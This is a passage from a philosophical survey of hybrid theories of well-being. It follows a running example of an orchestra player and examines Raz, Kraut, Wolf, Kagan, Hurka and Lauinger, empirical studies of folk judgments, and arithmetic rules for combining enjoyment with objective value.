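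The remaining question is how far apart in time the good and the pleasure may be. Parfit's wording suggests that they must coincide, since he speaks of engaging in activities *while* strongly wanting to. An example from Adams, which Woodard quotes, makes this hard to accept. A woman swims the English Channel. She is weary, anxious and cold, and finds most of the swim unpleasant, but afterward she savors the achievement. Adams thinks we may say that the swim is something she enjoys in her life. Tessa could be in the same position if she is terrified until the last chord of the June concert and then delighted for a week.

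Woodard suggests that we may feel less comfortable when years or decades separate the good from the pleasure. Suppose Tessa forgets the concert at once and then, thirty years later, finds a recording and is thrilled by how well they played. Did the concert benefit her, and if so, when? One answer is that the good is an achievement, which she still has because it is still true that she helped to bring off that performance. In that case the good and the pleasure coincide, and the length of the gap makes no difference. This answer also satisfies Hawkins's condition that people respond positively to a good at the time it benefits them.

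The answer suits achievements better than activities. If an evening's playing is good simply as an activity, it is over that night. If the player first remembers it fondly decades later, the memory looks like a new pleasure, and it is hard to see it as a delayed benefit from that evening.

### Pursuing, loving and appreciating the good

Some philosophers have preferred a more active kind of engagement than enjoyment, because enjoyment can come to a person who has done nothing to get it. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that well-being consists mainly in succeeding at worthwhile goals. As Woodard explains, "goals" covers projects, relationships, ambitions and commitments, so belonging to the orchestra can be one of Tessa's goals. If she sets out to get through a Brahms symphony respectably in June and does so, the success makes her life go better even if she never enjoyed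 it. Raz adds that success must come through the person's own efforts.

Raz and the enjoyment theorists disagree most clearly about casual pleasures. One evening Tessa drops in on a friend's orchestra and sight-reads for fun. She enjoys good music, so Adams and Kagan can easily say that she benefits. But the evening serves no long-term goal of hers, so it is much less clear what Raz could say in its favor.

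Raz requires goals to be worthwhile for a reason independent of intuitions about icicles. He thinks people pursue goals because they believe the goals have value. On Woodard's interpretation, Raz takes well-being to be success in practical life, which includes reasoning well about what to do, and a person who pursues a worthless goal has failed to see that it is worthless. So if the orchestra were a waste of time, Tessa would have failed in her aim of spending her evenings on something worthwhile. The argument is attractive because it connects the objective condition with what Tessa herself cares about. It is less convincing for an icicle fanatic who never thought that icicles mattered and simply wanted to knock them down.

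Raz is an imperfect example of a joint-necessity theorist. He allows that well-being also depends on how well a person's biological needs are met, and he calls success in one's goals the major determinant of well-being rather than the only one. Woodard adds that, as far as he knows, Raz never says outright that success in worthless goals contributes nothing to well-being.

Kraut's 1994 paper, which introduced the icicle fanatic, set at least three conditions for a good life. A person must love something, the thing must be worth loving, and the person must be related to it in the right way. Love here seems to cover a range of attitudes, including desire. It is steadier than pleasure, so Tessa can love playing in the orchestra through a month of dreary rehearsals. She also meets the third condition, unlike a former member who loves the orchestra just as much but has moved abroad and no longer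 plays with it or hears it.

By 2007 Kraut had given up this view and decided that the fulfillment of desires was no part of what makes things good for people. Fanciullo places Kraut's work of that year among the theories on which well-being consists in enjoying the good, or something quite like it, and reports that Kraut had abandoned that idea too by 2018.

Stephen Darwall holds that a good human life consists of activities in which people appreciate worth and merit, though he too claims only that this is the major source of a person's good. Such appreciation is a direct experience and does not require a theory of value. Wolf (2010), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, praises his description of the experience for not over-intellectualizing it. Tessa has it when the violas take over the melody and she hears, as she plays, why the passage is worth getting right. She could meet her June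 goal without having it, if nerves kept her attention on her fingers. Raz would then count the concert as a clear success for her, while Darwall would find little good for her in it. A cellist who enjoys Tuesdays for the company and hears little in the music isn't appreciating the music either, although he may be appreciating the worth of his friends.

### Why Wolf's formula is about meaning

Susan Wolf's formula, "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", closely resembles the joint-necessity schema. She also requires the person to create, protect, promote or honor the valuable thing in some way, not just admire it from a distance. Tessa, who loves orchestral music and helps to make it, meets all these conditions.

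Wolf develops the idea through the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemn to roll a stone up a hill forever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods take pity on him and inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would make Sisyphus's life very good. Wolf thinks something desirable would still be missing, because the work remains futile. She then supposes that the rolling stone, unknown to Sisyphus, scares off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. Now he is fulfilled and his work does some good, but he doesn't care about that good, and Wolf finds his life no more meaningful than before. Hurka complains that the word "meets" in Wolf's formula could mean either that the attraction is to the valuable thing or merely that the two occur together. The vulture case shows that Wolf must require the attraction to be to the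 valuable thing, not merely to occur alongside it.

Wolf's conditions are very similar, but her subject is meaning, which is narrower than well-being. She treats it as one way in which a life can be good, distinct from both happiness and morality. She grants that riding a roller coaster or eating a hot fudge sundae can be a real pleasure, but thinks such pleasures, even many of them, are unlikely to make anyone's life feel fulfilling.

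Meaning can also compete with a person's own good. Wolf describes staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume. She does it out of love, not because she thinks it is better for herself. She also says that practicing the cello may take more time than is best for the cellist's well-being. If Tessa sleeps too little for weeks because she wants the Brahms to sound right, Wolf can call the practice meaningful and entirely justified, and still allow that a less busy spring would have been better for Tessa.

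Adams (2010), in *Comment*, would separate meaning from enjoyment even further. Wolf doubts that involvement in something valuable gives a life meaning if the person doesn't find it fulfilling. Adams disagrees, citing Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer who tried to kill Hitler on July 20, 1944. The plot failed, and someone who spoke to Stauffenberg late that evening thought he looked "indescribably sad". Adams believes that Stauffenberg's life was extremely meaningful, and would have been even if, in his disappointment, he had judged it meaningless. Its meaning required love for something worthwhile and purposes that made sense in light of that love. Adams's own account of well-being requires enjoyment, so he can say that Stauffenberg's last evening had great meaning but did him very little good.

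## Unenjoyed goods and trivial pleasures as objections

Joint-necessity theorists have to say that a good thing doesn't benefit someone who doesn't care about it, and that enjoying something worthless doesn't benefit anyone either. Critics find one or both of these claims hard to believe.

Brad Hooker makes this objection to Raz in a passage that Woodard quotes. Hooker agrees that the best lives contain successful pursuit of worthwhile goals. But suppose Ajay's success in pursuing such goals stays the same while he gains a little passive pleasure unrelated to them. Perhaps a friend introduces him to a drink he savors every night before bed, or he begins to have especially pleasant dreams. Hooker thinks Ajay is now better off, if only slightly.

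The example works well against Raz, since Ajay pursues neither the drink nor the dreams as goals. Adams and Kagan can answer the case of the drink more easily, because a very good drink may have some excellence, as Adams thinks a good meal does. But if Ajay dreams every night that he is sliding down an endless banister, and loves it, it is hard to find anything excellent that he is enjoying.

Hooker also thinks that a worthwhile achievement can benefit someone who never pursued it, and even someone who resents or rejects it. Woodard finds a similar objection in Sarch (2012), *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure*, that having or achieving something good contributes something to a person's well-being even if they don't enjoy it. Suppose two mathematicians lead equally dull lives. Both took up the subject for the salary and get nothing else from it, and each publishes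 what colleagues regard as a deep theorem. One proof is correct, but the other contains a mistake that nobody ever finds. If unenjoyed achievements count, the mathematician with the correct proof is slightly better off. On a joint-necessity theory, the two are equally well off.

### Comparing two lives

In each of these examples, we imagine two lives that differ in one respect and ask whether one is better for the person living it. If it is, the thing that differs can contribute to well-being in those circumstances. The method works only if we exclude side effects, so Ajay's drink must not help him sleep, and his dreams must not put him in a better mood at work.

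Woodard describes a starker version that compares two lives. The first contains many pleasures, all of them in worthless things, and nothing else of value. The second is the same but contains no pleasure. He expects us to want to say that the pleasures make the first life somewhat better.

In Hooker's version, Ajay's dreams might benefit him only because his life already contains other goods, such as worthwhile success. Woodard's version rules this out, but it is hard to imagine a life without pleasure as neutral. Most people will picture boredom or gloom, so they may be reacting to something bad in that life. Hooker's version avoids this problem because Ajay's life before the dreams was ordinary. The two versions have different weaknesses but support the same answer, which makes the objection from trivial pleasures strong. The example of the mathematicians is less persuasive, because many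 people will be unsure whether the sound proof benefits its author.

### Denying the intuition

A joint-necessity theorist can deny that an unenjoyed achievement benefits anyone. Woodard admits that this may seem blunt, but points out that a hedonist must say the same about these cases. Philosophers don't usually treat the intuition about unenjoyed achievements as a decisive objection to hedonism, so they should not treat it as decisive against a joint-necessity theory.

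Hedonism may seem easier to defend here than a hybrid theory. Hedonists hold that achievements are never constituents of well-being, whereas hybrid theorists think that a theorem can make its author better off once he enjoys it. The hybrid theorist therefore seems to owe an explanation of why the theorem does nothing for him before then. Woodard replies that this position looks unstable only to someone who has not taken seriously the claim that the achievement and the enjoyment are both necessary. That seems right, and Parfit made the same point about wholes and their parts.

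It is much harder to defend denying that Ajay's pleasant dreams benefit him. Hedonists think they do. Desire theorists can agree if he wants to have them, and so can the many objective-list theorists who put pleasure on their lists. Very few other theorists would agree with a joint-necessity theorist that the dreams do nothing for Ajay. The comparison with hedonism also makes the joint-necessity theory look slightly better than it should, because a hedonist has to reject only one of the two intuitions and a joint-necessity theorist has to reject both.

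### A life that goes well and a person who is well off

Kagan tries to explain the intuition about unenjoyed goods without accepting that they add to well-being. In a passage that Woodard quotes, Kagan says that a person's life might be going fairly well even though they are not particularly well off. He suspects that this is true of people who have objective goods but take no pleasure in them. If so, someone who thinks that the sound proof makes a difference is right that it makes the mathematician's life go better, but wrong if they think it adds to his well-being.

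The idea comes from Kagan's earlier suggestion that a person is nothing more than a body and a mind, while a person's life also includes facts about other things. If a man's wife secretly despises him, his marriage is worse than he thinks, and perhaps his life is too, though her contempt changes nothing in his body or mind. The mathematicians likewise differ only in something outside their bodies and minds, which is whether a published proof contains a mistake.

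The claim that unenjoyed goods belong to a person's life but lie outside the person fits some of them badly. Doualy's knowledge of medieval Japan, for example, is a fact about her mind, so the claim gives no reason to change their mind to anyone who thinks this knowledge does her a little good.

The appeal to body and mind is also awkward for Kagan's own theory, which says that well-being is enjoying objective goods. Suppose one woman enjoys a real friendship, and another enjoys a sham friendship that she will never discover is fake. Their minds may be just alike, but only the first woman has the objective good, so Kagan's theory implies that only she benefits. Kagan therefore needs another way to separate the person from the life. If he says only that unenjoyed goods belong to the life, he assumes what his opponents deny.

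Woodard raises the further problem that people may not be able to tell which kind of value their intuition is about. An objector can insist that hers is about well-being. Asking what a friend would wish for the mathematician purely for his own sake may not separate the two kinds of value, because a friend could wish him a good life as well as a good condition.

In any case, the distinction doesn't help with Ajay. His dreams change almost nothing in his life except how he feels, so it would be odd to say that they improve his life without making him better off.

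### Bodily pleasure as enjoyment of a good

Another way to deal with trivial pleasures is to argue that most of them are not trivial. Adams thinks there may be fairly little enjoyment of things that are not excellent. He suggests that enjoying physical pleasure is normally enjoying healthy life, which is an excellence. Kagan considers the stronger claim that every sensory pleasure is enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body. A theorist who accepts this claim can agree with Hooker that Ajay's nightly drink benefits him and still hold that nothing benefits him unless it is good.

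The stronger claim is useful in cases where people are not healthy. A dying patient who enjoys a sip of cold water surely gets some benefit, and it is more plausible to say that she enjoys a part of her body that still works than that she enjoys healthy life.

Neither suggestion covers every pleasure. Woodard mentions the pleasure someone might take in counting grains of sand, which isn't sensory. Nor is the pleasure in the banister dream, since the sliding is imaginary and Ajay's body is lying still. A theorist could reply that Ajay is enjoying the good working of his brain, but then every pleasure would be enjoyment of a good, even that of the man who enjoys counting blades of grass, and the objective condition would exclude nothing.

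The drink example also raises a difficulty. Kagan requires people to believe that what they enjoy is good, but Ajay is thinking about the taste of the drink and may never have considered the merits of his tongue. If this indirect connection is enough, it is hard to see why the orchestra player who is pleased only about impressing her employer should fail Kagan's test.

The suggestion also brings back a problem that hybrid theorists hoped to avoid. Eating chocolate and rolling in mud, Hurka's examples of mindless pleasure, are bodily pleasures. If they count as enjoyment of the good, and more intense pleasure always means more benefit, a life devoted to them could again be the best life. To prevent this, Kagan would have to limit how much the enjoyment of one's body can contribute to well-being.

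### People who lack the desire for a good

Kagan suggests that bodily pleasure always comes with a good. In *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* (2013), Lauinger addresses the other half of the objection by arguing that the main human goods nearly always come with a desire for them.

He works with a theory he calls desire-objectivism. It lists basic goods, such as accomplishment, aesthetic experience, health, friendship, knowledge and pleasure, each of which is part of a person's well-being if, and only if, and because, the person desires it. Someone who desires a basic good can benefit from a particular instance of it without desiring that instance. For example, someone who wants aesthetic experience can benefit from a song they didn't know existed.

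The missing-desires objection is that some people might lack one of these desires. On Lauinger's theory, health would not be part of the well-being of a person who did not want it, which objective-list theorists find absurd. Lauinger adapts the objection from the philosopher David Brink, who argued that a simple, one-dimensional life is very bad for people with normal capacities. Brink thought that a person who would still aspire to such a life after ideal deliberation is worse off for it.

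Lauinger replies that nearly everyone has a stable, built-in desire for each basic good. He uses "desire" to mean a motivation to bring something about for its own sake, which a person need not feel or notice. He infers these desires from what people do. If a man takes the subway to a museum to look at paintings and flies to the mountains to look at the view, Lauinger thinks a single desire to experience beauty explains both trips better than two unconnected desires would. People everywhere also spend much of their lives pursuing friendship, health and accomplishment, and he doubts that this is a coincidence.

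Lauinger then turns to people who seem to be exceptions. An extreme introvert who spends her days alone may want friendship but fear being hurt or hate any change to her routine. A severely depressed man who stays in bed may want to accomplish something but want more to avoid further pain, and may believe that he would fail anyway. Lauinger argues that people with anorexia want to be thin but still within the healthy range, and fall below it because they misperceive their bodies. This last claim is too sweeping, since some people with anorexia know that they are dangerously underweight.

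Lauinger accepts that a few people lack one of the desires. Many autistic people want friends but find friendship difficult. Donna Williams, an autistic author, told her doctor that she wanted to make real friendships and that it hurt that she could not get past the first step. But Lauinger thinks that some severely autistic people have no appreciable desire for friendship and cannot take in the friendship others offer. He concludes that friendship is not part of their well-being, because nobody can benefit from a good they cannot engage in.

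This may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection in general. A person who cannot take part in friendship lacks that good, and the objection is most pressing for people who have a good they don't want. Someone can be healthy without wanting to be, but objectors should perhaps not rely on health, since Heathwood's man in the coma gives us a reason to doubt that it is good in itself. Knowledge is a better example, because a person can plainly have it without caring about it.

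Lauinger's treatment of knowledge shows the main weakness of his answer. If nearly everyone has a built-in desire for knowledge, then Doualy presumably has it too, and her history course gave her some of what she desires. On his theory the course was good for her, even though cases like hers were a large part of the reason for adding an engagement condition. A motive she never feels does little to make the course less alienating. Quinn's Radio Man also has a motive, and he gets nothing from acting on it. Lauinger describes his view as "about as close as a view of well-being can be to objectivism", but he gets that close partly by weakening the protection against alienation that made hybrid theories attractive.

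Lauinger also counts a case only if there is good evidence that it could happen in a world like ours, and he assumes that a person has the basic desires unless something shows otherwise. These rules make sense for a claim about human psychology, but less so for a claim about what *explains* a benefit. If everyone wanted knowledge, we could not tell by looking at actual people whether knowledge benefits them partly because they want it or would benefit them anyway. The obvious way to find out is to imagine someone who doesn't want it.

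### Experiments on lay judgments

Much of this dispute depends on intuitions about particular cases, so it would help to know the intuitions of people who have no theory to defend. Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron studied these in *Happiness and Well-Being*, a 2019 manuscript that Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues summarize in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (2024). Two of their experiments described a man who is cheerful and satisfied only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants judged him mostly by his state of mind, though the deception affected their answers about whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" more than those about whether he was happy. Two further experiments combined good or bad circumstances with good or bad states of mind. State of mind again mattered far more, but the effect of circumstances was still "sizeable".

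Bronsteen and colleagues then ran two studies of their own. In the first, 1,253 people recruited online each read one story about a man named Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player. They answered the question "How well did Richard's life go for him?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Each story varied either his happiness, his success or how far his career was what he wanted, and held the other two constant.

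| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Getting what he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

The rating of 5.77 is awkward for the view that enjoyment is necessary. In the painting version, the Richard with this rating becomes one of the most celebrated artists of his time and goes through life without strong feelings either way. Participants still thought his life had gone quite well for him. But Richard had wanted to be a painter since he was young, so Raz or Kraut could say that he was engaged with his work, and only an enjoyment theorist has to disagree with the participants. The Richard who never wanted his career was rated 5.59, which seems to count against theories that require desire. But he was as happy as in the other versions of that story, so he may have enjoyed the work.

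The second study, with 1,128 participants, set happiness against success and getting what one wants. Jenny, for instance, was either a cheerful small-town ballet teacher or a miserable star in Paris. Characters who were happy but unsuccessful received an average well-being rating of 5.02, compared with 3.89 for those who were successful but unhappy. Happy characters who had not got what they wanted averaged 5.57, compared with 3.71 for unhappy characters who had. Perceived happiness also predicted participants' judgments of well-being better than perceived success or satisfaction did. Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that ordinary people think all three matter, and that happiness matters most.

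These results give some support to Hooker's view of Ajay, because people who give happiness so much weight are unlikely to think that his dreams count for nothing. The support is indirect, since none of the happy characters was happy about something worthless. Even at his least successful, Richard spends his time painting, and Jenny teaches children to dance.

The studies provide less evidence about unenjoyed goods. Richard was happy in all the stories that varied his success, and the unhappy Jenny differed from the happy one in both success and mood. Neither study compared two joyless people who differed only in achievement, as the mathematicians do. Kneer and Haybron's combined stories come closer, but an average effect of good circumstances does not show that they help people who get no satisfaction from them.

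The wording of the question is a further problem. "How well did Richard's life go for him?" is a natural way to ask about well-being, and one philosophers often use, but it mentions both the life and the person, which Kagan wants to keep apart. Participants could have been rating either. There is some evidence that people evaluate lives in more than one way. *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (Kneer and Haybron 2023) described characters who took part in socially approved wrongdoing against outsiders. Most participants were much less willing to say that such a character had a good life, but no less willing to call the character happy. This fits Kagan's idea that a life can be better or worse in ways that don't affect how the person is faring. However, these stories differed morally, so the result doesn't establish that people would also treat a joyless achievement as good for the life alone.

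Philosophers seem to have different views from the public. In a 2020 survey of the profession that Bronsteen and colleagues cite, 53% accepted an objective-list theory, 19% a desire theory and 13% hedonism. Philosophers may react differently to the cases, or they may share the public's reaction but reject it for theoretical reasons.

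## Hybrid theories that do not require both parts

If Ajay's pleasant dreams do him some good, then not every benefit requires objective value. A hybrid theorist can admit this and give up only the claim that both parts are necessary. She can still hold the weaker idea that hybrid theorists share, that how much one factor adds to a person's well-being depends on which other factors are present. Woodard calls this idea holism.

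Woodard uses a toy theory to illustrate a form of holism milder than joint necessity. In this theory, well-being is the sum of two contributions, one from a person's enjoyment of a thing and one from the thing's goodness. Enjoyment and goodness each contribute something without the other, and each contributes more as the other increases. Woodard draws this as a pair of graphs and warns that relationships this simple may not be very plausible.

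### Three rules for combining enjoyment and value

Let E be how much a person enjoys something and G how good the thing is objectively. The product rule, E × G, is a joint-necessity theory. The sum rule, E + G, is ordinary pluralism. A mixed rule, E + G + 0.25EG, adds a bonus to the sum when both are present. The 0.25 is illustrative, because nobody knows how to measure E or G.

| | E | G | E × G | E + G | E + G + 0.25EG |
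| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoyed friendship | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Unenjoyed achievement | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Delighted grass counting | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Only comparisons within a column mean anything. The 16 and the 12 don't imply that friendship matters more on the product rule.

The sum and mixed rules give the same result whenever one factor is missing, but they differ in how much an extra point of enjoyment is worth. It is always worth one point under the sum rule, but 1 + 0.25G under the mixed rule, which is one point for grass counting and two for the friendship. The mixed rule can therefore separate the two poetry readers from Hurka's example. Suppose the poems are worth 4 and each woman has 4 points of enjoyment, but the bored reader's comes from her chocolate. Both women score 8 under the sum rule. Under the mixed rule, the woman who delights in the poems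 scores 12 and the bored reader scores 8.

The mixed rule also implies that Ajay's dreams benefit him a little. Its drawback is that enough delight in grass counting (an E of 13, say) would be better than the enjoyed friendship. A theorist who dislikes that result could make each further point of worthless enjoyment count for less. Holism permits many ways of doing this, and Woodard (2019), in *Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, says that the class of hybrid theories is much larger than people usually realize.

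### Choosing a concert for a friend

Woodard quotes an example from Heathwood in which the choice of rule matters. We want to reward a friend with the best possible evening. She would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert and would only mildly enjoy hearing Miles Davis, but according to some hybrid theory his music is much more worthy of enjoyment. Heathwood thinks such a theory can wrongly imply that we benefit her most by sending her to hear Miles Davis.

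Suppose that Madonna scores 9 for enjoyment and 3 for value, and Miles Davis 3 and 10.

| Rule | Madonna | Miles Davis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E × G | 27 | 30 |
| E + G | 12 | 13 |
| E + G + 0.25EG | 18.75 | 20.5 |
| 3E + G | 30 | 19 |

Woodard replies that Heathwood's objection applies only to some hybrid theories, since others give priority to enjoyment. The last row does this by counting enjoyment triple, though any weight above about 1.17 would reverse the result of the sum rule. Tripling enjoyment doesn't change the ranking under the product rule, because it triples both scores and leaves Miles Davis ahead by 90 to 81. A defender of that rule would have to make a bigger change, such as squaring E, which gives Madonna 243 and Miles Davis 90.

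The friend would enjoy either concert, so both satisfy the resonance constraint. But even if a theory makes enjoyment necessary, she could still feel alienated from it if it implies that the evening she finds merely pleasant is better for her than the one she would love. The rule that triples enjoyment favors the Madonna concert, but it also implies that Doualy's history course did her some good. A theory can therefore avoid one kind of alienation without avoiding the other.

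Giving enjoyment extra weight doesn't completely solve the problem, because a sufficiently great performance would still rank above Madonna. To rule that out, a theorist would have to use objective value only to break ties. The example doesn't justify going that far, because we usually choose a reward to please someone, which may bias our judgment toward enjoyment. A grandparent choosing a book for a child might reasonably give more weight to how good the book is.

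### Hurka's argument that these theories are objective

Hurka argues that, in theories on which well-being is enjoying the good, the enjoyment is not fundamentally subjective, even though it looks like the subjective half of a hybrid. The case of the bored reader showed that being a pleasure is not enough. The pleasure must be fitting, meaning that a positive attitude responds to something that deserves one. Whether delight fits a poem doesn't depend on any further attitude of the reader's, such as being glad that she is delighted. Hurka concludes that these theories combine two objective features.

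To test this, Hurka considers fitting attitudes that are unpleasant. Someone who is ashamed of a malicious desire has a negative attitude toward something bad, and this shame is as fitting as the reader's delight. If the shame and the desire together also have some extra value, perhaps not enough to outweigh the badness of the desire, then fittingness explains that value and pleasantness does not. A hybrid theorist could insist that only pleasant attitudes add this value, but Hurka sees no rationale for this, since the reader's delight and pleasure in chocolate are both pleasant.

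Hurka also doubts that there is a bonus. He imagines a Picasso who paints only for money and would count blades of grass if it paid better. This Picasso might have plenty of other pleasures, and Hurka thinks painting would still make his life considerably better than counting grass would. Hurka's opposite case is Aristotle, whose physics was largely false. If Aristotle took pleasure in what he believed was knowledge of the laws of motion, Hurka thinks the pleasure was significantly good because it was a fitting attitude to knowledge.

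These cases weaken the evidence for holism. Suppose understanding physics and delighting in it is worth 12, and understanding it without delight is worth 4. On the mixed rule, the 8-point difference is 4 for the delight and 4 for the combination. A pluralist can say instead that fitting delight is worth 8 by itself. To decide between them, we would have to know whether Aristotle's delight was worth 4 or 8, and nobody's intuitions are that precise. Hurka accepts that a hybrid theory may still be true.

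### Attitudes that reflect value and attitudes that create it

Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, hold that a theory is subjective because of the role it gives to warrantless attitudes, such as a liking for one flavor over another. They distinguish two roles an attitude can play. In the Type 1 role, an attitude benefits a person only because its object has objective value that merits the attitude. In the Type 2 role, an attitude makes something good for a person even though nothing about the thing merits the attitude. Pure subjectivists put no limits on the Type 2 role, but hybrid theorists may limit it, for example by denying that people benefit from getting immoral things they want.

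Kagan's theory gives attitudes only the Type 1 role, so by this standard it is fully objective, as Hurka also thinks. Wall and Sobel point out that objectivists can therefore answer the charge of alienation without conceding anything to subjectivism, by saying that objective goods are worth little without warranted enjoyment.

Wall and Sobel argue that such a theory cannot explain how people benefit in matters of taste. Someone who greatly prefers Lagavulin whisky to Talisker benefits more from a glass of Lagavulin. Neither whisky's taste deserves to be liked more, so the preference isn't a response to greater value, yet it makes the Lagavulin better for that person.

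An objector could say that the good thing is the combination of the taste and the liking. Nobody has to like the combination for it to be good, so its value would be objective. Wall and Sobel reply with a tennis analogy. If Roger Federer would win at doubles with any partner, but his current partner could win only with him, the partner would be obtuse to claim equal credit. Similarly, the liking would have made a different taste good, but the taste provides no benefit without the liking. This account of where the benefit comes from is persuasive, even if someone still prefers to call the benefit objective.

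In his later work on reasons, Parfit accepted that likings for present sensations can give us reasons, but denied that desires can. Wall and Sobel find no argument in Parfit for treating the two differently, so they suggest one. A person can't be misinformed about a sensation they are having, and liking it doesn't conflict with any objective value. But some desires also meet these conditions. Someone may want to complete a collection of trivial objects, know exactly what they are, and neglect nothing important to get them. Wall and Sobel conclude that satisfying such a desire can benefit the collector too.

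Wall and Sobel call the resulting theory a robust hybrid because it gives a large role to both kinds of value. An objective good can benefit someone who doesn't care about it, so a child whose parents make her learn the violin may gain something even if she never comes to appreciate it. A warranted love of the violin would increase the benefit. Unwarranted attitudes can also benefit people, even when no objective good is involved. They offer no formula, but the three terms of the mixed rule match these claims fairly well. G is the unloved good, 0.25EG is the bonus for warranted love, and E is the value that attitudes create.

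On this view, even the grass counter gains something. Wall and Sobel say it would matter to an adviser who cared about him whether he counted grass because he wanted to or without any interest. That may be true, but counting without interest is likely to be tedious, so the adviser may only want to spare him the tedium. The example gives much less support to the claim that Kraut's icicle fanatic benefits when he gets what he wants and feels nothing.

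The theory is more attractive when applied to choices between good things. In *Hybrid Goods*, Wall and Sobel (2025) discuss single goods, such as friendship, whose value is partly objective and partly a result of warrantless attitudes. Suppose two people would make equally good friends for Tessa, or have merits that nobody could rank, and she simply prefers one of them. Her preference doesn't reflect any superior merit, yet it seems to make that friendship better for her. If objective goods are often impossible to rank, warrantless preferences may settle much more important choices than which whisky to drink.

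The word "hybrid" now covers two different classes of theory. For Woodard, Kagan's theory is a hybrid and the sum rule is not, because only Kagan makes the factors interact. For Wall and Sobel, the sum rule is a hybrid and Kagan's theory is not, provided that E includes warrantless enjoyment.

### A smaller role for resonance

Since Wall and Sobel think that unloved goods can benefit people, they have to reject the resonance constraint as philosophers usually understand it, which they call the Benefit Constraint. They argue that anyone who believes in objective goods is already under pressure to reject it. To support this, they compare it with the Betterness Constraint, according to which, if a person values A more than B after careful deliberation, B cannot contribute more to their well-being than A.

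The Miles Davis concert meets the Benefit Constraint, but a theory that ranks it above the Madonna concert violates the Betterness Constraint. Wall and Sobel find the two principles equally intuitive. A hybrid theorist has to give up the Betterness Constraint, since otherwise objective value could only break ties, and Wall and Sobel see no reason why the Benefit Constraint should then be beyond question.

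There may be such a reason, since the friend at the Miles Davis concert has a pleasant evening, while Doualy gets nothing from her course. Someone can think that what is good for a person need not be what they would like best, but must offer them something. The argument therefore gives some reason to doubt the resonance constraint but does not refute it.

Wall and Sobel keep a lesser role for resonance. They accept that some goods, including friendship, require enjoyment. A violinist who sees no point in playing will probably practice badly and so get less of the good. In matters of taste, a person gets no benefit without a favoring attitude. They also think a good life as a whole must be acceptable on both parts of the theory, though not every benefit within it requires both. Severe enough suffering can ruin a life full of knowledge and friendship, and no amount of pleasure makes a debased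 and pointless life a good one.

### Combining bad things

Missing out on a good is different from suffering something bad. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, imagines setting out to buy an ice cream and being stopped by excruciating back pain. He misses the pleasure of the ice cream and also suffers the pain. A complete theory therefore needs an account of ill-being, or what is bad for a person in itself. Kagan (2014), in *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, warns that it is far from obvious how to extend even familiar theories of well-being to cover it.

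The product rule is a simple extension, but it goes badly wrong when both values are negative. Suppose a man suffers (−3) over the collapse of his marriage, which is itself bad (−3). Multiplying the two gives +9, the same as if he had enjoyed (3) something good (3). The sum rule gives a more sensible −6.

The mixed rule reduces the problem but does not remove it. The man scores −3.75, and he would score −3 if he felt nothing, so his suffering hardly counts. If the collapse were worse, at −5, he would score −4.25 with the suffering and −5 without it, so the rule would imply that his misery makes him better off.

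This result resembles Hurka's suggestion that a fitting pain has some value, so it is not just a quirk of the arithmetic. But it is hard to believe that grief makes the man better off, which is what the rule is supposed to measure, even though we may well admire him for grieving and think less of him if he shrugged.

A hybrid theorist could say that hating something bad is bad for a person, just as loving something good is good for them. Bruno-Niño (2022), in *Ill-being as Hating the Bad?*, argues that the central idea of hybrid theories is not plausible for ill-being. For example, if harm required both something objectively bad and a negative attitude towards it, many ordinary headaches would harm nobody. Bruno-Niño finds serious difficulties both with giving an account of ill-being that mirrors the account of well-being and with the more modest aim of explaining every case of ill-being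 in the same way.

Mathison also concludes that hybrid theories give an implausible account of ill-being. He distinguishes restrictive theories, which require both parts, from permissive ones, which let either part count alone. A permissive theorist can at least say that a headache is bad simply as pain. The easiest way to repair the mixed rule is to apply the bonus only when E and G are both positive, and otherwise just add them. The man then scores −6, and a headache of −3 with no bad object scores −3. This makes the theory asymmetrical, but that may be tolerable. Mathison finds asymmetries in most theories of well-being. He thinks, for example, that autonomy is good for people but its complete absence is neutral.

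The negative half of each scale also needs an interpretation. For G, Kagan asks what the opposite of knowledge is, and ignorance and false belief are both candidates. For E, Pallies argues that the attitudes that make things good for us differ in kind from those that make things bad for us. He describes two violinists playing at a party. Newbie expects the guests to ignore her and would be thrilled to have their attention. Diva takes their attention for granted and would hate to be ignored. Attention would be very good for Newbie, and lacking it would be very bad for Diva, but neither would be much affected by the opposite outcome. A single number for how strongly each prefers attention would not capture this difference.

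In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, Heathwood (2022) tentatively favors a desire theory on which what is bad for people is getting what they are averse to, rather than failing to get what they want. The question of what makes a life go badly is pressing for permissive hybrids because a theory that recognizes more sources of well-being risks admitting more sources of ill-being too, as Bronski (2025) points out in *Pessimism, Well-Being, and the Goodness of Lives*. Bronski's hybrid allows later good fortune to redeem earlier suffering, so the order of events in a life matters as well as the total good and bad in it.

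### Hawkins's threshold

A hybrid theory can also do without objective goods. Hawkins (2010), in *The subjective intuition*, combines two facts about a person's psychology, their informed preferences and their underlying mood, and gives mood priority when it is bad enough. She calls the theory SKETCH because she has not worked out the details.

Her example is Savita, who grew up believing that a woman should be subservient and thinks that living this way is good for her. Her husband is unkind and works her hard, and she is always hungry because men and boys eat first by local custom. She could learn all about more equal societies and still prefer her own ideal, so a theory that relies on informed preferences may rate her miserable life too highly.

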